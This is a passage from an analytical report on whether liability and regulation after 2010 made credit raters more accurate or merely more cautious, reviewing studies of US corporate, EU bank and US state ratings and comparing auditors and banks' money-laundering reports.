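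A change in the bond market could have the same effect. The study's sample contains actively traded bonds, but the average yield for each grade also includes bonds that trade less often. If investors became more willing after the crisis to accept low yields on bonds they could easily sell, the bonds in the sample would look safer than their ratings implied before both upgrades and downgrades.

The price reactions are some evidence that raters did more than become harsher. If they had only downgraded sound companies too early, and investors had known it, prices should have fallen less on each downgrade. Instead, prices fell more. The result was almost identical when Jankowitsch and colleagues extended the window to 10 and 30 days on either side of the downgrade, so investors do not seem to have quickly changed their minds. For non-financial companies, raters most plausibly became more cautious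 and also gave investors more new information, which is consistent with the theory that a penalty can raise both effort and caution.

### Did raters lose private information?

Section 939B ended the raters' exemption from the fair-disclosure rule on 4 October 2010, about ten weeks after the new liability took effect. The raters' loss of private information could therefore also explain the weaker reactions to downgrades.

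Lawyers disagreed about whether the repeal changed anything, as Ashiq Ali, Ningzhong Li and Hoyoun Kyung explain on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The raters argued that the rule had never listed them among the people to whom companies may not selectively disclose information. They also relied on a separate exception for anyone who agrees to keep the information confidential, which their contracts with companies already required. Some lawyers accepted these arguments, while others doubted that Congress would be content if nothing changed.

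Ederington, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bond Ratings Informative?*, tested how the repeal affected prices. They studied S&P's rating changes for industrial companies in the 32 months on either side of the repeal. They excluded changes made within a few days of other important company news, such as an earnings report or a merger, which left 991 downgrades and 652 upgrades. They also studied companies that S&P had placed on Credit Watch, a list it uses to warn investors that a rating may soon change.

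| Average abnormal return | Before the repeal | After the repeal | Is the difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, downgrades | −2.26% | −0.52% | Yes |
| Shares, warnings of a possible downgrade | −3.81% | −0.18% | Yes |
| Bonds, downgrades | −0.535% | −0.405% | No |

An abnormal return is the return on a share or bond minus the return on a suitable benchmark. The bond figures are converted from the study's standardised measure for a bond of average volatility. After the repeal, neither share price reaction was distinguishable from zero. Bonds still fell on downgrades and, if anything, reacted more strongly to warnings of a possible downgrade.

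Ederington and colleagues conclude that shareholders used to learn companies' private information through ratings, and that the repeal ended this. They argue that bond prices kept reacting because many investors face rules about the ratings of the bonds they may hold, so a downgrade forces or encourages them to sell whether or not it contains new information. In support, they found that bond prices reacted more strongly when a rating crossed the investment-grade line, while share prices did not.

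The change is hard to attribute to the repeal because all but the last ten weeks of the "before" period (February 2008 to the start of October 2010) fall in what Jankowitsch and colleagues count as the crisis. Share prices were exceptionally volatile then, so a two-day fall of 2.26% was less unusual than it would have been in 2012. Ederington and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing each return by the share's usual volatility, and got similar results. But they measured volatility over a year that ended six months before the rating change. For a downgrade in October 2008, that year ended in April, before the worst of the crash, so the correction would have been too small.

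The contrast between shares and bonds doesn't establish private information as the explanation either. If raters had begun to issue cautious downgrades that contained little news, share prices would also have stopped reacting while forced selling continued to move bonds. A loss of information might also be hard to detect in bond prices, though the average bond reaction did shrink by about a quarter. Bonds normally respond less than shares to company news, and only 281 of the 915 companies had usable bond data.

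Ali, Li and Kyung looked at timing instead of prices. They expected managers to keep quiet mainly about bad news, in the hope that later results would bury it, so raters would have to wait for the company's published earnings before downgrading it. They report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that, in data from 2006 to 2014, downgrades became more likely to come on the day of an earnings announcement or in the five days after it. They found the same shift when they used periods of 10 and 30 days, and when they used managers' earnings forecasts instead of earnings announcements.

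Fear of punishment explains this result less easily than it explains the price evidence. A rater that fears missing a default should downgrade earlier, and, as the three authors point out, greater liability should make it more eager to get bad news privately. But fear could still produce the pattern. If a rater lowers its threshold for downgrading, a disappointing earnings report will push more companies past it, so more downgrades will follow earnings reports even if the rater knows as much as before. A rater that expects to defend its work in court may also prefer to wait for a published document it can cite.

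A shift towards downgrades after earnings could also distort the price evidence. If a company reports bad results on Monday and a rater downgrades it on Wednesday, its bonds may fall because of the results, but a researcher using an 11-day window would attribute the fall to the downgrade. More cases like this after the Act would make downgrades look more informative than they were. Jankowitsch and colleagues got the same results after removing all rating changes within 10 days of an earnings announcement, so such downgrades are unlikely to explain the stronger reactions they found.

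Their finding that investors no longer anticipated downgrades of non-financial companies is also hard to reconcile with raters losing a lot of private information. If raters had come to depend on published accounts, investors reading the same accounts should have anticipated more downgrades. The two kinds of evidence are consistent if raters lost some private information but responded faster to public information.

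The new liability and the repeal came only ten weeks apart, with too few downgrades in between to separate their effects by date. Comparing companies would be a better test. The liability covers ratings of every company, but the repeal should matter most for companies that used to tell raters much more than they told the public. If downgrades had become less informative only for those companies, the repeal would be the more likely cause.

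### Split ratings, third ratings and the investment-grade line

Split ratings, where two raters give the same bond different grades, offer another way to tell the two explanations apart. Moody's and S&P should have disagreed less after the Act if fear pushed them towards the same safe answer, and more if each had less private information and had to rely more on its own judgement. *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on the Informational Content of Credit Ratings* finds that split ratings of newly issued bonds became more common, which favours the explanation that raters lost information. This evidence is not decisive, because splits would also become more common if one rater grew more cautious than the other.

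The same study finds that companies became less likely to ask Fitch to rate a new bond. Fitch usually gives a third opinion after Moody's and S&P. When those two place a bond on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, Fitch's rating can decide how investors' rules classify it. A third rating is worth less if fewer rules refer to ratings, so companies may have stopped paying for it because of Section 939A, not because they thought Fitch's analysis had become worse.

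*Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings and the Quality of the Corporate Information Environment* reports that third ratings became less informative after the Act. When a third rating decided whether a company counted as investment grade, it affected borrowing costs much less than before. The study also finds that companies without a third rater adjusted their reported earnings more and had less stable sales and cash flow. It treats this as a cost of losing an outside monitor, but companies with something to hide may have been more likely to forgo a third rating.

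The investment-grade line may have lost some of its importance for bond prices in general. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that before the crisis, a downgrade across the line lowered the price of a non-financial bond by 0.86 points more than other downgrades did, and the price of a financial bond by 1.38 points more. After the Act, the extra falls were 0.13 and 0.51 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Ederington and colleagues did find an extra reaction at the line, but this does not contradict the later results, because they estimated one figure for both of their periods and the earlier period fell mostly within the crisis.

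Federal rules' reduced reliance on ratings would explain the weaker reaction to downgrades that crossed the line, but the rules did not change all at once. The Federal Reserve's version took effect only in June 2012, and state insurance regulators kept using ratings for corporate bonds. The estimates for the years after the Act also rest on few downgrades that crossed the line. A weaker reaction to these downgrades is little evidence about accuracy, since it may only mean that fewer investors had to sell. When Jankowitsch and colleagues excluded every rating change that crossed the line, they still found stronger reactions to downgrades of non-financial bonds.

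### Low-rated companies borrowed and invested less

Companies acted as if raters had become harsher. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance* (Sharma, Adhikari and colleagues, 2022) finds that companies with low ratings issued significantly less debt and invested significantly less after the Act than similar unrated companies. Low-rated companies have the most to fear from harsher raters because a further downgrade would be very expensive for them.

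The study uses difference-in-differences. Suppose low-rated companies cut their investment by 5% after 2010, while similar unrated companies cut theirs by 2%. The method assumes that the economy alone would have led the low-rated companies to cut 2% too, so it attributes the remaining 3 percentage points to the Act. The unrated companies serve as a comparison group, which Dimitrov and colleagues lacked.

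The comparison between rated and unrated companies fails if something else affected the two groups differently. Rated companies can sell bonds to the public, while unrated ones usually depend more on banks, and bond and bank credit recovered differently from the crisis. Sharma and colleagues report that neither the supply of credit nor the crisis explains their results.

Even if the Act was the cause, the result doesn't show which part of it mattered. A company that could no longer explain its plans to a rater in private might also postpone a large investment, fearing that the rater would misread it. Removing ratings from federal rules is a less likely cause, because it should have made a downgrade less harmful and given companies less reason to avoid one.

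The companies' behaviour also doesn't show that the ratings they feared were wrong. A weak company would cut its borrowing whether it expected raters to be unfairly harsh or to notice risks they used to overlook. Sharma and colleagues say that the threat of a downgrade rose regardless of a company's credit quality, but they take this from earlier research. Even if that research overstated how much harsher raters had become, the paper's own result still shows that companies believed, or at least acted as if they believed, that a downgrade had become more likely.

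### Fewer and better acquisitions

Basnet, Blomkvist and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Acquisition Activity*, find that the Act also reduced acquisitions by rated companies, especially speculative-grade ones. Like the study of borrowing, theirs starts from the view that the Act made downgrades more likely without changing the companies' underlying credit quality.

Basnet and colleagues find that acquisitions paid for in cash and those paid for in shares both fell significantly. They conclude that companies were avoiding the general risk of an acquisition, such as paying too much or failing to make the combined business work. A buyer that pays in cash often has to borrow, which can lead directly to a downgrade, while a buyer that pays with its own shares takes on no new debt to finance the purchase. If companies had worried only about debt, they could have switched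 from cash to shares instead of cutting back on acquisitions.

The deals that still went ahead were better on average. Share prices responded more favourably when companies announced them, and the buyers were more likely to receive an upgrade afterwards. So some of the abandoned deals were probably poor, and shareholders of the companies that abandoned them may have gained from the threat of a downgrade. But the average would also rise if companies gave up deals that were only modestly profitable. Suppose a company has three possible deals, worth $10 million, $4 million and $1 million to its shareholders. If it makes only the first, the average gain per deal doubles from $5 million to $10 million, but the total falls from $15 million to $10 million.

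Harsher ratings can therefore hurt companies that are never downgraded, because these companies give up borrowing, investment or acquisitions to avoid a downgrade. Baghai and colleagues found that companies responded similarly to the longer tightening of standards before 2010. A count of false warnings does not include this harm.

The companies' response also affects how accurate ratings appear. If speculative-grade companies take fewer risks because they fear a downgrade, fewer of them will default. More of their ratings will then count as false warnings, even though the threat of a downgrade helped prevent the defaults.

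## European banks, US states and the enforcement of the rules

The evidence from ratings of American companies comes from only one law and one recovery. Europe wrote its own rules for raters at about the same time, and its banks' ratings fell. The Dodd-Frank Act also covered ratings of US state governments, which had long complained that raters were too harsh. One study finds that those ratings rose. Ratings seem to have become more accurate after the Enron scandal, when Congress had threatened to regulate raters but had not yet done so.

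### European banks under a new supervisor

The European Union tightened its rules in three steps. From September 2009, raters had to disclose their models, past performance and conflicts of interest. In July 2011 the newly created European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) took over supervising them, with the power to fine them. In May 2013 a further regulation gave both investors and issuers the right to sue raters for damages. Issuers are more likely to complain that their ratings are too low than too high, so this liability was less one-sided than liability in the United States.

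Jones and colleagues studied 758 banks and other financial institutions in 27 EU countries from January 2006 to June 2016, using monthly ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Like Dimitrov and colleagues, they asked whether institutions with similar accounts received worse ratings after the change. European banks rarely default because governments usually step in first, so they counted a speculative grade as a false warning only if the bank went a year without a default, a liquidation, government support or a forced merger.

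| Compared with before July 2011 | July 2011 to May 2013 | After May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative grade | 1.36 times as high | 1.51 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.47 times as high | 2.00 times as high |

The figures for July 2011 are less informative than they look. The models include a separate adjustment for each country in each calendar year, which removes any difference between years, such as between German ratings in 2010 and in 2012. 2011 is the only year with months both before and after the change, so the estimate compares the first half of that year with the second. The banks' accounts are annual, so they cannot explain a change within the year. But the euro debt crisis worsened sharply in the second half, which gave raters an obvious reason to downgrade banks even without a new supervisor.

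Jones and colleagues report similar results when they exclude the five countries hit hardest by the crisis and when they leave out the yearly adjustments, though they do not give the figures. They also argue that ratings normally become more accurate in a downturn, so a downturn could not have produced more false warnings. That argument is weak because the number of false warnings depends mostly on the number of speculative grades, which rises when banks are in trouble.

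The further change in May 2013 is better evidence because it comes from comparing months within 2013, when the worst of the crisis had passed. The odds of a speculative grade rose by about another 12% and the odds of a false warning by about 36%, just as raters became liable for damages.

### What share prices showed

Jones and colleagues tested whether the ratings were informative by measuring how the share prices of 107 listed institutions moved around each rating announcement, after adjusting for market movements.

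| Average abnormal share return | Before July 2011 | After July 2011 | Is the difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative announcements | −0.60% | +0.03% | Yes |
| Downgrades alone | −0.36% | −0.22% | No |
| Warnings of a possible downgrade | −1.21% | +0.72% | Yes |
| All positive announcements | −0.19% | +0.12% | No |
| Upgrades without advance notice | +0.28% | +1.65% | Yes |

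The reaction to bad news weakened mainly for warnings of a possible downgrade and changed little for downgrades themselves. There were only 70 such warnings before July 2011 and 80 after it, at a time when bank shares were swinging widely. Part of the decline may also have been intended. ESMA had set out to discourage investors from selling automatically whenever a rater downgraded a bank, and if it succeeded, prices would react less even to accurate downgrades.

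The evidence on upgrades is even thinner, and rests partly on 24 unannounced upgrades after July 2011. In a separate model with more controls, shares reacted more strongly to upgrades between July 2011 and May 2013, but the difference was no longer significant after that. If raters were checking upgrades more carefully because they feared being sued, the reaction should have been strongest after May 2013, when investors could sue.

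### Conservatism or reputation?

Jones and colleagues conclude that raters lowered their ratings to avoid punishment, and that concern for reputation had little effect. They adapted the American test, which was based on Fitch's market share. Because Fitch is strong in European bank ratings, they used the market share of S&P, the smallest of the three raters in that market. S&P's share ranged from zero in Estonia to an average of 40% in Luxembourg. Where it was low, Moody's and Fitch faced less competition and, by the usual argument, had more valuable reputations to protect.

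Raters' behaviour changed by about the same amount in both groups of countries, and the test was precise enough to rule out a gap as large as the American one. At the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals, the increase in the odds of a speculative grade was about 1.4 times as large in the low-competition countries as in the others, and the increase in the odds of a false warning was about 1.7 times as large. In the American study, the increase in the odds of a false warning was about six times as large in the industries with the least competition.

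That is evidence against one version of the reputation hypothesis, in which raters protect their reputation separately in each country. But Moody's uses the same name across Europe, so if it had become more anxious about its reputation there, its ratings would have fallen in every country. Fear of a supervisor with authority over the whole EU would have had the same effect, so the test can't be used to distinguish between the two motives.

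In a second test, Jones and colleagues examined the year after each of three events that damaged the raters' reputations: the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, S&P's downgrade of Greece to speculative grade in April 2010, and the US Justice Department's lawsuit against S&P in February 2013. They found lower ratings and more false warnings only for events after July 2011, and the lawsuit was the only one of the three after that date. In the year after it, the odds of a speculative grade were about 6% higher and the odds of a false warning about a fifth higher, on top of the effect of the new rules. The two earlier events had no detectable effect.

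A lawsuit that could cost a rater more than a billion dollars damages its reputation, but it is also the kind of punishment that raters fear under the conservatism hypothesis. Lehman and Greece embarrassed the raters without leading to lower bank ratings, so this result arguably supports conservatism better than the market-share test does.

### What European raters were fined for

Jones and colleagues suggest that Europe differed from America because ESMA enforced its rules more actively than the SEC during the years they studied. The dates of the fines don't support this. Their data end in June 2016, and ESMA had fined only one rater by then. That was DBRS, which was fined €30,000 and whose ratings are not in the study. The SEC, meanwhile, had reached a settlement of about $58 million with S&P in January 2015 over its ratings of commercial mortgage securities.

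The table is based on *Sanctions and Enforcement*, ESMA's list of its cases, except for the latest fine, which comes from a press release (ESMA, 2026).

| Year | Rater | Fine | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | S&P | None | Suggested by mistake that it had downgraded France |
| 2015 | DBRS | €30,000 | Inadequate procedures, compliance and records |
| 2016 | Fitch | €1,380,000 | Gave Slovenia too little notice of a downgrade; disclosed ratings before publication |
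| 2017 | Moody's | €1,240,000 | Faults in presenting ratings and disclosing methods |
| 2019 | Fitch | €5,132,500 | Conflicts of interest involving a large shareholding |
| 2020 | Scope | €640,000 | Failings in applying its method for covered bonds |
| 2021 | Moody's | €3,703,000 | Conflicts of interest involving large shareholdings |
| 2023 | S&P | €1,110,000 | Published ratings before issuers had announced the securities |
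| 2024 | Scope | €2,197,500 | Internal controls and conflicts of interest |
| 2025 | Modefinance | €420,000 | Used ESMA's name in a way that suggested its approval |
| 2026 | Moody's | €2,145,000 | Sent ESMA incorrect data |

ESMA also took action against five Nordic banks for issuing ratings without authorisation and fined one of them, Danske Bank, €495,000. All these fines total about €18.5 million over more than a decade.

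No rater on the list was fined because a rating had proved too high. Grading borrowers more harshly would not have avoided these fines, since a BB rating requires the same records and disclosures as a BBB one. Two of the first three cases arose from downgrades. In the most recent case, from July 2026, ESMA said the errors affected only the data Moody's German company had submitted, not the ratings on its website. Moody's European companies held 29.63% of the EU market in 2025 (ESMA, 2026).

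If fear of ESMA made raters cautious in 2011 and 2013, they must have been guessing at what it might do, because they had no record to judge it by. They may have expected it to treat the failure of a highly rated bank as proof of bad work. By 2026 they had seen a dozen years of fines for poor procedures. A rater that learned from this record would have spent money on compliance staff, and its caution should have faded. The study ends too early to show whether that caution faded.

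### Settlements in the United States

American authorities imposed much larger penalties, and these were for generous ratings. The Justice Department accused S&P of defrauding investors by inflating its ratings of structured products. S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion, more than 50 times the total of ESMA's fines, and Moody's settled separately in 2017.

Both cases concerned ratings from before the financial crisis, so neither depended on the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 933 made it easier for private plaintiffs to sue, but a settlement with the government doesn't show how a court would apply it. Still, a rater grading a weak company in 2013 had reason to take notice. Whatever the new law might eventually cost raters, the old law had already led to a very large claim over ratings alleged to be too optimistic.

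The Justice Department's lawsuit makes it harder to attribute the whole change in American ratings to the Act. The department sued during the last months covered by deHaan's study and after the period covered by Dimitrov and colleagues. The lawsuit cannot explain the lower ratings of 2010 to 2012 unless raters expected it, but the studies that run to 2014 or later measure the combined effect of the Act and the lawsuit.

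### State governments complained of harshness

Critics had accused the raters of grading municipal bonds, which state and local governments issue, too harshly. Municipal borrowers defaulted less often than companies with the same rating, and state officials told Congress in 2008 that low ratings were costing taxpayers money. Moody's and Fitch acknowledged that many of their municipal ratings were too low relative to their corporate ones.

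Connecticut sued the raters over this in July 2008. It settled in October 2011 for a $900,000 credit towards future ratings, according to Johnson, Abbas and LaFontant in *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields*. They add that 16 states and the District of Columbia had sued the raters by 2013, and treat this as a sign of how widespread the complaint was. But Jones and colleagues describe the District of Columbia's case against S&P as being about inflated ratings of structured products, so the total seems to include suits with opposite complaints.

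Even so, a rater of state bonds had reason to fear criticism for being too harsh and little reason to fear a default. The rater's loss from a false warning (F in the earlier example) had risen. A rater that wanted to stay out of trouble would then give states higher ratings, though the same motive leads it to give companies lower ones.

The Act itself pushed in the same direction. Section 938 required the SEC to make raters use each symbol consistently for all types of security, so that a state rated AA would be about as safe as a company rated AA. Johnson and colleagues trace this provision to a 2008 bill written specifically to help municipal borrowers.

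### Did S&P's ratings of states rise?

Johnson and colleagues examined S&P's year-end ratings of 38 states from 2004 to 2014. The ratings apply to general obligation bonds, which a state promises to repay from all its revenues, including taxes. Controlling for debt, revenue, unemployment and other measures, they report that a state was 2.7 times as likely to receive a higher rating after the Act as before it. They also report fewer downgrades and more upgrades, and conclude that the threat of penalties had disciplined S&P.

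The paper's figure of 2.7 comes from a misreading of its own model. It is e raised to the power of the coefficient, 0.99, which would be an odds ratio in a logit model. The paper uses an ordered probit, in which the coefficient is measured in standard deviations of an underlying score. For a state with an even chance of AA+ or better before the Act, a shift of 0.99 would raise that chance to 84%, making the odds more than five times as high.

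That would be an enormous change, yet the ratings themselves barely moved.

| States, of 38 | End of 2004 | End of 2009 | End of 2010 | End of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA+ | 14 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| AA | 14 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| AA- or lower | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Nearly all the improvement came before 2010. Each grade had the same number of states at the end of 2009 as at the end of 2010, which the study counts as after the Act.

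The large coefficient must therefore come mainly from the controls. Unemployment was much higher after the recession than before it, so the model predicted lower ratings. When S&P left its ratings unchanged, the difference appeared in the results as generosity. The study by Dimitrov and colleagues may have the reverse problem. A rater that looked past the business cycle could therefore appear too strict with companies and too generous to states without changing its standards for either.

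The tests of other starting dates support the same conclusion. The coefficient is 0.59 if the "after" period begins in 2008, 0.83 for 2009 and 0.99 for 2010. Johnson and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the effect grew as the law approached. But the coefficient drops to 0.40 for 2011. Moving 2010 into the "before" period should not cut the estimate of a lasting effect by more than half, but it could easily do so if the result depended on that year, when unemployment was very high and ratings had not followed it.

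### The count of upgrades and downgrades

A more basic problem is that the study's findings on rating changes are inconsistent. It estimates that, each year after the Act, S&P made 0.10 fewer downgrades per state, 0.08 more upgrades and 0.14 fewer rating changes in all. Every change is either an upgrade or a downgrade, so the first two figures should add up to the third, but they add up to a fall of only 0.02. If the figures for downgrades and for all changes are right, upgrades must have become slightly rarer.

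The yearly averages in the paper support that reading. They imply 19 upgrades and 11 downgrades in the six years from 2004 to 2009, and 7 upgrades and 8 downgrades in the four years from 2011 to 2014. Upgrades fell from about three a year to fewer than two, while downgrades stayed at about two. S&P may still have downgraded fewer states than expected in a weak economy, but the claim that it upgraded more looks like an error.

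Johnson and colleagues also treat fewer rating changes as a sign of accuracy, but a rater that never changed its ratings would score perfectly on that measure. They could not test accuracy directly because that requires defaults, and state governments almost never default.

### New scales and new criteria

In 2010, Moody's and Fitch openly moved their municipal ratings to a new scale to match their corporate ratings. Many bonds received higher grades even though the agencies' view of the borrowers had not changed. Johnson and colleagues chose S&P because S&P said it had made no such change, and they argue that recalibration therefore cannot explain their results.

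But S&P had also said that it began phasing in a single scale for all borrowers before the Act. A gradual recalibration would raise ratings over several years, and the table of states shows such a rise between 2004 and 2009. When Johnson and colleagues let their model change after the Act, they found that S&P appeared to give different weights to population, debt and the share of revenue from taxes. They read this as a response to the new penalties. But S&P also published its method for rating states in 2011, and the change in weights could equally reflect new criteria. A rater may adopt new criteria for many reasons, including that its two main competitors had just raised their grades.

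If S&P corrected a long-standing bias against states, its ratings became more accurate in one sense, because AA states and AA companies became more similar in credit risk. But raising the ratings of a whole class of borrowers, like lowering those of a whole class of companies, takes no extra investigation, so this is not the improvement that the disciplining hypothesis predicts.

### Yields on state bonds

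Johnson and colleagues also examined yields on 22,785 newly issued state bonds. A bond rated one step lower paid about 0.105 percentage points more before the Act and about 0.139 points more afterwards. They conclude that investors trusted the ratings more after the Act and so distinguished more sharply between grades.

Investors could also have charged more for the same risk. After a financial crisis, lenders usually want a higher return on all but the safest bonds, even if their opinion of the raters has not changed. The result contrasts with deHaan's finding that corporate lenders gave less weight to ratings after the crisis. The two findings are compatible if investors in state bonds, many of them private individuals, had fewer other ways to judge a borrower.

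Yields also fell by about 0.36 points after the Act, even for bonds with the same rating. This figure has the same limitation as the European one because the model adjusts for each calendar year, so it compares bonds issued before and after July within 2010. The study found no significant change for 1,600 bonds without a rating and concludes that the Act lowered yields through ratings. However, 1,600 is also the number of bonds the study had dropped for lack of rating information, so some of these bonds may have had ratings that were missing from the database.

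### After Enron

Enron, an American energy company, kept its investment-grade rating until days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Investors and politicians accused the raters of being slow, and Congress began to consider regulating them. In *An empirical analysis of changes in credit rating properties* (2009), Cheng and Neamtiu found that ratings then became timelier, more accurate and less volatile. Caution alone can't easily explain these changes. Cheng and Neamtiu concluded that raters had not been using the best methods available to them, and improved once their market power was under threat.

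Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2019), in *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, found a related change by comparing raters paid by borrowers with raters paid by investors. Before 2002, the investor-paid raters tended to change their ratings first and the others followed. Afterwards that lead shrank, and each group's rating changes helped to predict the other's. The comparison helps to rule out better news about companies as the only cause of the improvement, because both groups could read the same news.

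Raters had more to correct in 2002 than in 2010, which would explain why a threat worked better than a law. Before 2002 they had grown more lenient towards speculative-grade companies, where most defaults occur. According to Alp, most of the growth in the number of rated companies came from speculative-grade ones receiving their first rating, so raters seem to have been generous in a part of the market that was growing fast. Stricter and more careful work there could catch defaults that raters had been missing. The corporate ratings that Dimitrov and colleagues studied had no missed defaults within a year for the 2010 law to prevent.

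The complaints were also different. Raters accused of being slow can respond by reviewing companies more often, and lower ratings do not help them much if they still arrive late. After 2008 the complaint was that ratings had been too high, and a rater can respond to that by lowering them.

The threat of a law may also affect raters differently from a law already passed. Until Congress passed the first major statute on raters in 2006, the raters could hope that visibly better work would persuade it not to regulate them. Once the Dodd-Frank Act had passed, good work could no longer prevent it. Raters still risked a penalty for each bad rating, and they could reduce that risk through caution as well as skill. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two episodes cannot confirm it, and the raters had strong commercial reasons to recover investors' trust after Enron whatever Congress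 did.

Raters also showed caution in this episode, since Dimitrov and colleagues found lower ratings and more false warnings around 2001 too. Both accounts can be true, because pressure can make raters both work harder and act more cautiously.

### Strict in one market, generous in another

A rater can be more cautious with some kinds of ratings than with others. As deHaan points out, its corporate and structured finance ratings come from separate departments with different customers and incentives. Each department will set its threshold according to the consequences it faces for mistakes in its own market.

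When rating structured products, raters often worry more about losing business. Banks can design a new security to suit whichever rater is most lenient, and a few banks provide most of the fees. Jones and colleagues cite two studies of this market. Cohen and Manuszak (2013) studied more than 300 AAA-rated slices of commercial mortgage securities and found that Moody's and S&P became more lenient where Fitch was gaining market share, although the effect disappeared once Fitch was established. Flynn and Ghent (2017) studied the arrival of newer raters in structured finance and found that raters facing fierce competition cared more about keeping their market share than about protecting their reputations.

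The SEC's 2015 settlement with S&P shows that the Act did not end this. It concerned commercial mortgage securities that S&P rated in 2011, after the new penalties had taken effect. The SEC alleged that S&P had used more lenient assumptions than those it had published. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, S&P was rating companies too harshly during the same period.

Congress wrote the Act because of structured products. If both findings are right, the threat of penalties made raters most cautious in corporate ratings, where they had missed few defaults, and not cautious enough in structured products, the market that had caused the crisis.

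## Auditors, banks and doctors under similar threats

Auditors, banks and doctors also face punishment mainly for the problems they miss, and researchers have measured how each group responds. After the Enron scandal, large American audit firms seem to have become more accurate, while smaller ones mostly became more cautious. The evidence on banks is mixed. Doctors gave more care to patients who could sue, but the extra care did not measurably improve their health.

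### Auditors and the going-concern opinion

A company's accounts normally assume that it will stay in business for at least another year. An auditor who seriously doubts this must say so in the audit report, and this warning is called a going-concern opinion. If the company survives the year, the opinion was a false warning. If a company goes bankrupt after a clean report, the auditor missed a bankruptcy. (Studies of auditors call false warnings type I errors and missed bankruptcies type II errors, the reverse of the rating studies.)

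Most going-concern opinions are false warnings. *There's No Place Like Home* cites older studies in which only about 10% of the companies that received one filed for bankruptcy within a year. But Foster and Ward point out in *Usefulness of Going-Concern Evaluations after SOX* that many people recognise an audit failure only when a company goes bankrupt without a warning. This puts pressure on auditors to warn, but they also have a reason to hold back, because the company chooses and pays its auditor and may replace one that alarms its lenders for no reason.

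Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2005) studied 226 financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and found that auditors were more likely to have warned about those that failed after December 2001. *Going concern modifications, CPA firm size, and the Enron effect* (Nogler, 2008) examined 1,204 bankruptcies from 1997 to 2005. *Auditor Conservatism after Enron* (Read and Feldmann, 2010) lists both among the studies that found more going-concern opinions after the new law.

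Every company in these two samples went bankrupt, so the studies could count missed bankruptcies but not false warnings. They therefore cannot distinguish better judgement from greater caution.

Myers, Schmidt and Wilkins (2013), in *An Investigation of Recent Changes in Going Concern Reporting Decisions*, measured how often auditors failed to warn of a bankruptcy and how often they issued going-concern opinions to clients that survived. After 2001, smaller audit firms missed fewer bankruptcies but gave more false warnings, as they would have if they had only lowered their threshold for issuing a warning. The large international firms gave fewer false warnings without missing more bankruptcies, a result that a change of threshold alone cannot produce.

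However, the large firms' clients may have changed. If these firms dropped their shakiest clients after 2001 and smaller firms took them on, false warnings would have moved from large firms to small ones even if no auditor's judgement had improved. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also required much more extensive audit work, as Foster and Ward note, so the improvement may be due more to compulsory procedures than to fear.

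A later comparison, *Auditor size and going concern reporting* (Berglund, Eshleman and Guo, 2018), also favours the large firms. It found that the four largest gave fewer false warnings than other auditors, with no detectable difference in missed bankruptcies. If the large firms did improve under pressure, they differ from the raters in the main American study, who became most cautious where their reputations were most valuable.

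Pressure can make auditors too cautious as well. *Once Bitten Once Shy* (2016) cites DeFond and colleagues (2015), who found that auditors close to an SEC regional office issue more going-concern opinions than their clients' condition warrants. Such caution may not last. *The Global Financial Crisis*, a study of bankruptcies from 2004 to 2010, finds that auditors became more likely to warn before a bankruptcy once the crisis began. According to Rickling, Bitter and West, this caution lasted for two years after the crisis and then faded, mainly at the four largest firms.

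### Why more reports can contain less information

American banks that suspect a customer of laundering money must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the US Treasury that passes the information to investigators. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006; journal version 2011) explains how heavy fines for failing to report can make these reports less useful. The authorities fine banks that fail to report transfers that turn out to be money laundering, but not banks that report innocent customers. One bank even reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

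Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, 100 of which are money laundering. Checking a transfer costs $20 and gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the bank checks them all, it will mark 260 as suspicious, of which 80 are laundering and 180 are innocent. The other 740 include 20 cases of laundering. So about 31% of the suspicious transfers are laundering, compared with less than 3% of the rest.

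If the bank reports only the 260 transfers, investigators can tell which transfers are more likely to be laundering. In the model, the more likely a transfer is to be laundering, the more effort they put into it. Suppose their chance of uncovering the truth about a transfer is twice the chance that it is laundering. They will then uncover about 62% of the laundering that the bank reported and 5% of the laundering that it did not, or 50 cases in all.

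Reporting one of the other 740 transfers costs the bank $100 in staff time. If the bank stays silent, it will pay a fine only if the transfer is laundering (a 2.7% chance) and investigators find out (5.4%), which will happen about once in 685 cases. The bank will therefore stay silent if the fine is less than 685 times $100, or about $68,000.

If the fine is $100,000, reporting is cheaper even for transfers that look innocent, so the bank reports all 1,000. Investigators then know only that 10% of the transfers are laundering, as they did before the bank checked any of them. They investigate every transfer with the same moderate effort and uncover 20 cases, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

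| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Transfers reported, of 1,000 | Laundering uncovered, of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $2,900 | Does not check | 0 | 20 |
| About $10,600 to $68,000 | Checks, and reports suspicious transfers | 260 | 50 |
| Above about $68,000 | Checks, and reports everything | 1,000 | 20 |

Between about $2,900 and $10,600, neither the bank nor the investigators can settle on a fixed course of action. If the bank checks, investigators pay less attention to unreported transfers, so the bank can save money by not checking. If it stops, investigators look harder at those transfers, and the bank has reason to start checking again.

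The collapse is sudden because the model allows the bank's checks only two possible results. If the checks could show many degrees of suspicion, the reports would lose their value more gradually as the fine rose. The model also assumes that a short report cannot convey how suspicious the bank is. If banks could attach a reliable score to each report, investigators could ignore the low-scoring ones, and extra reports would do little harm beyond their cost.

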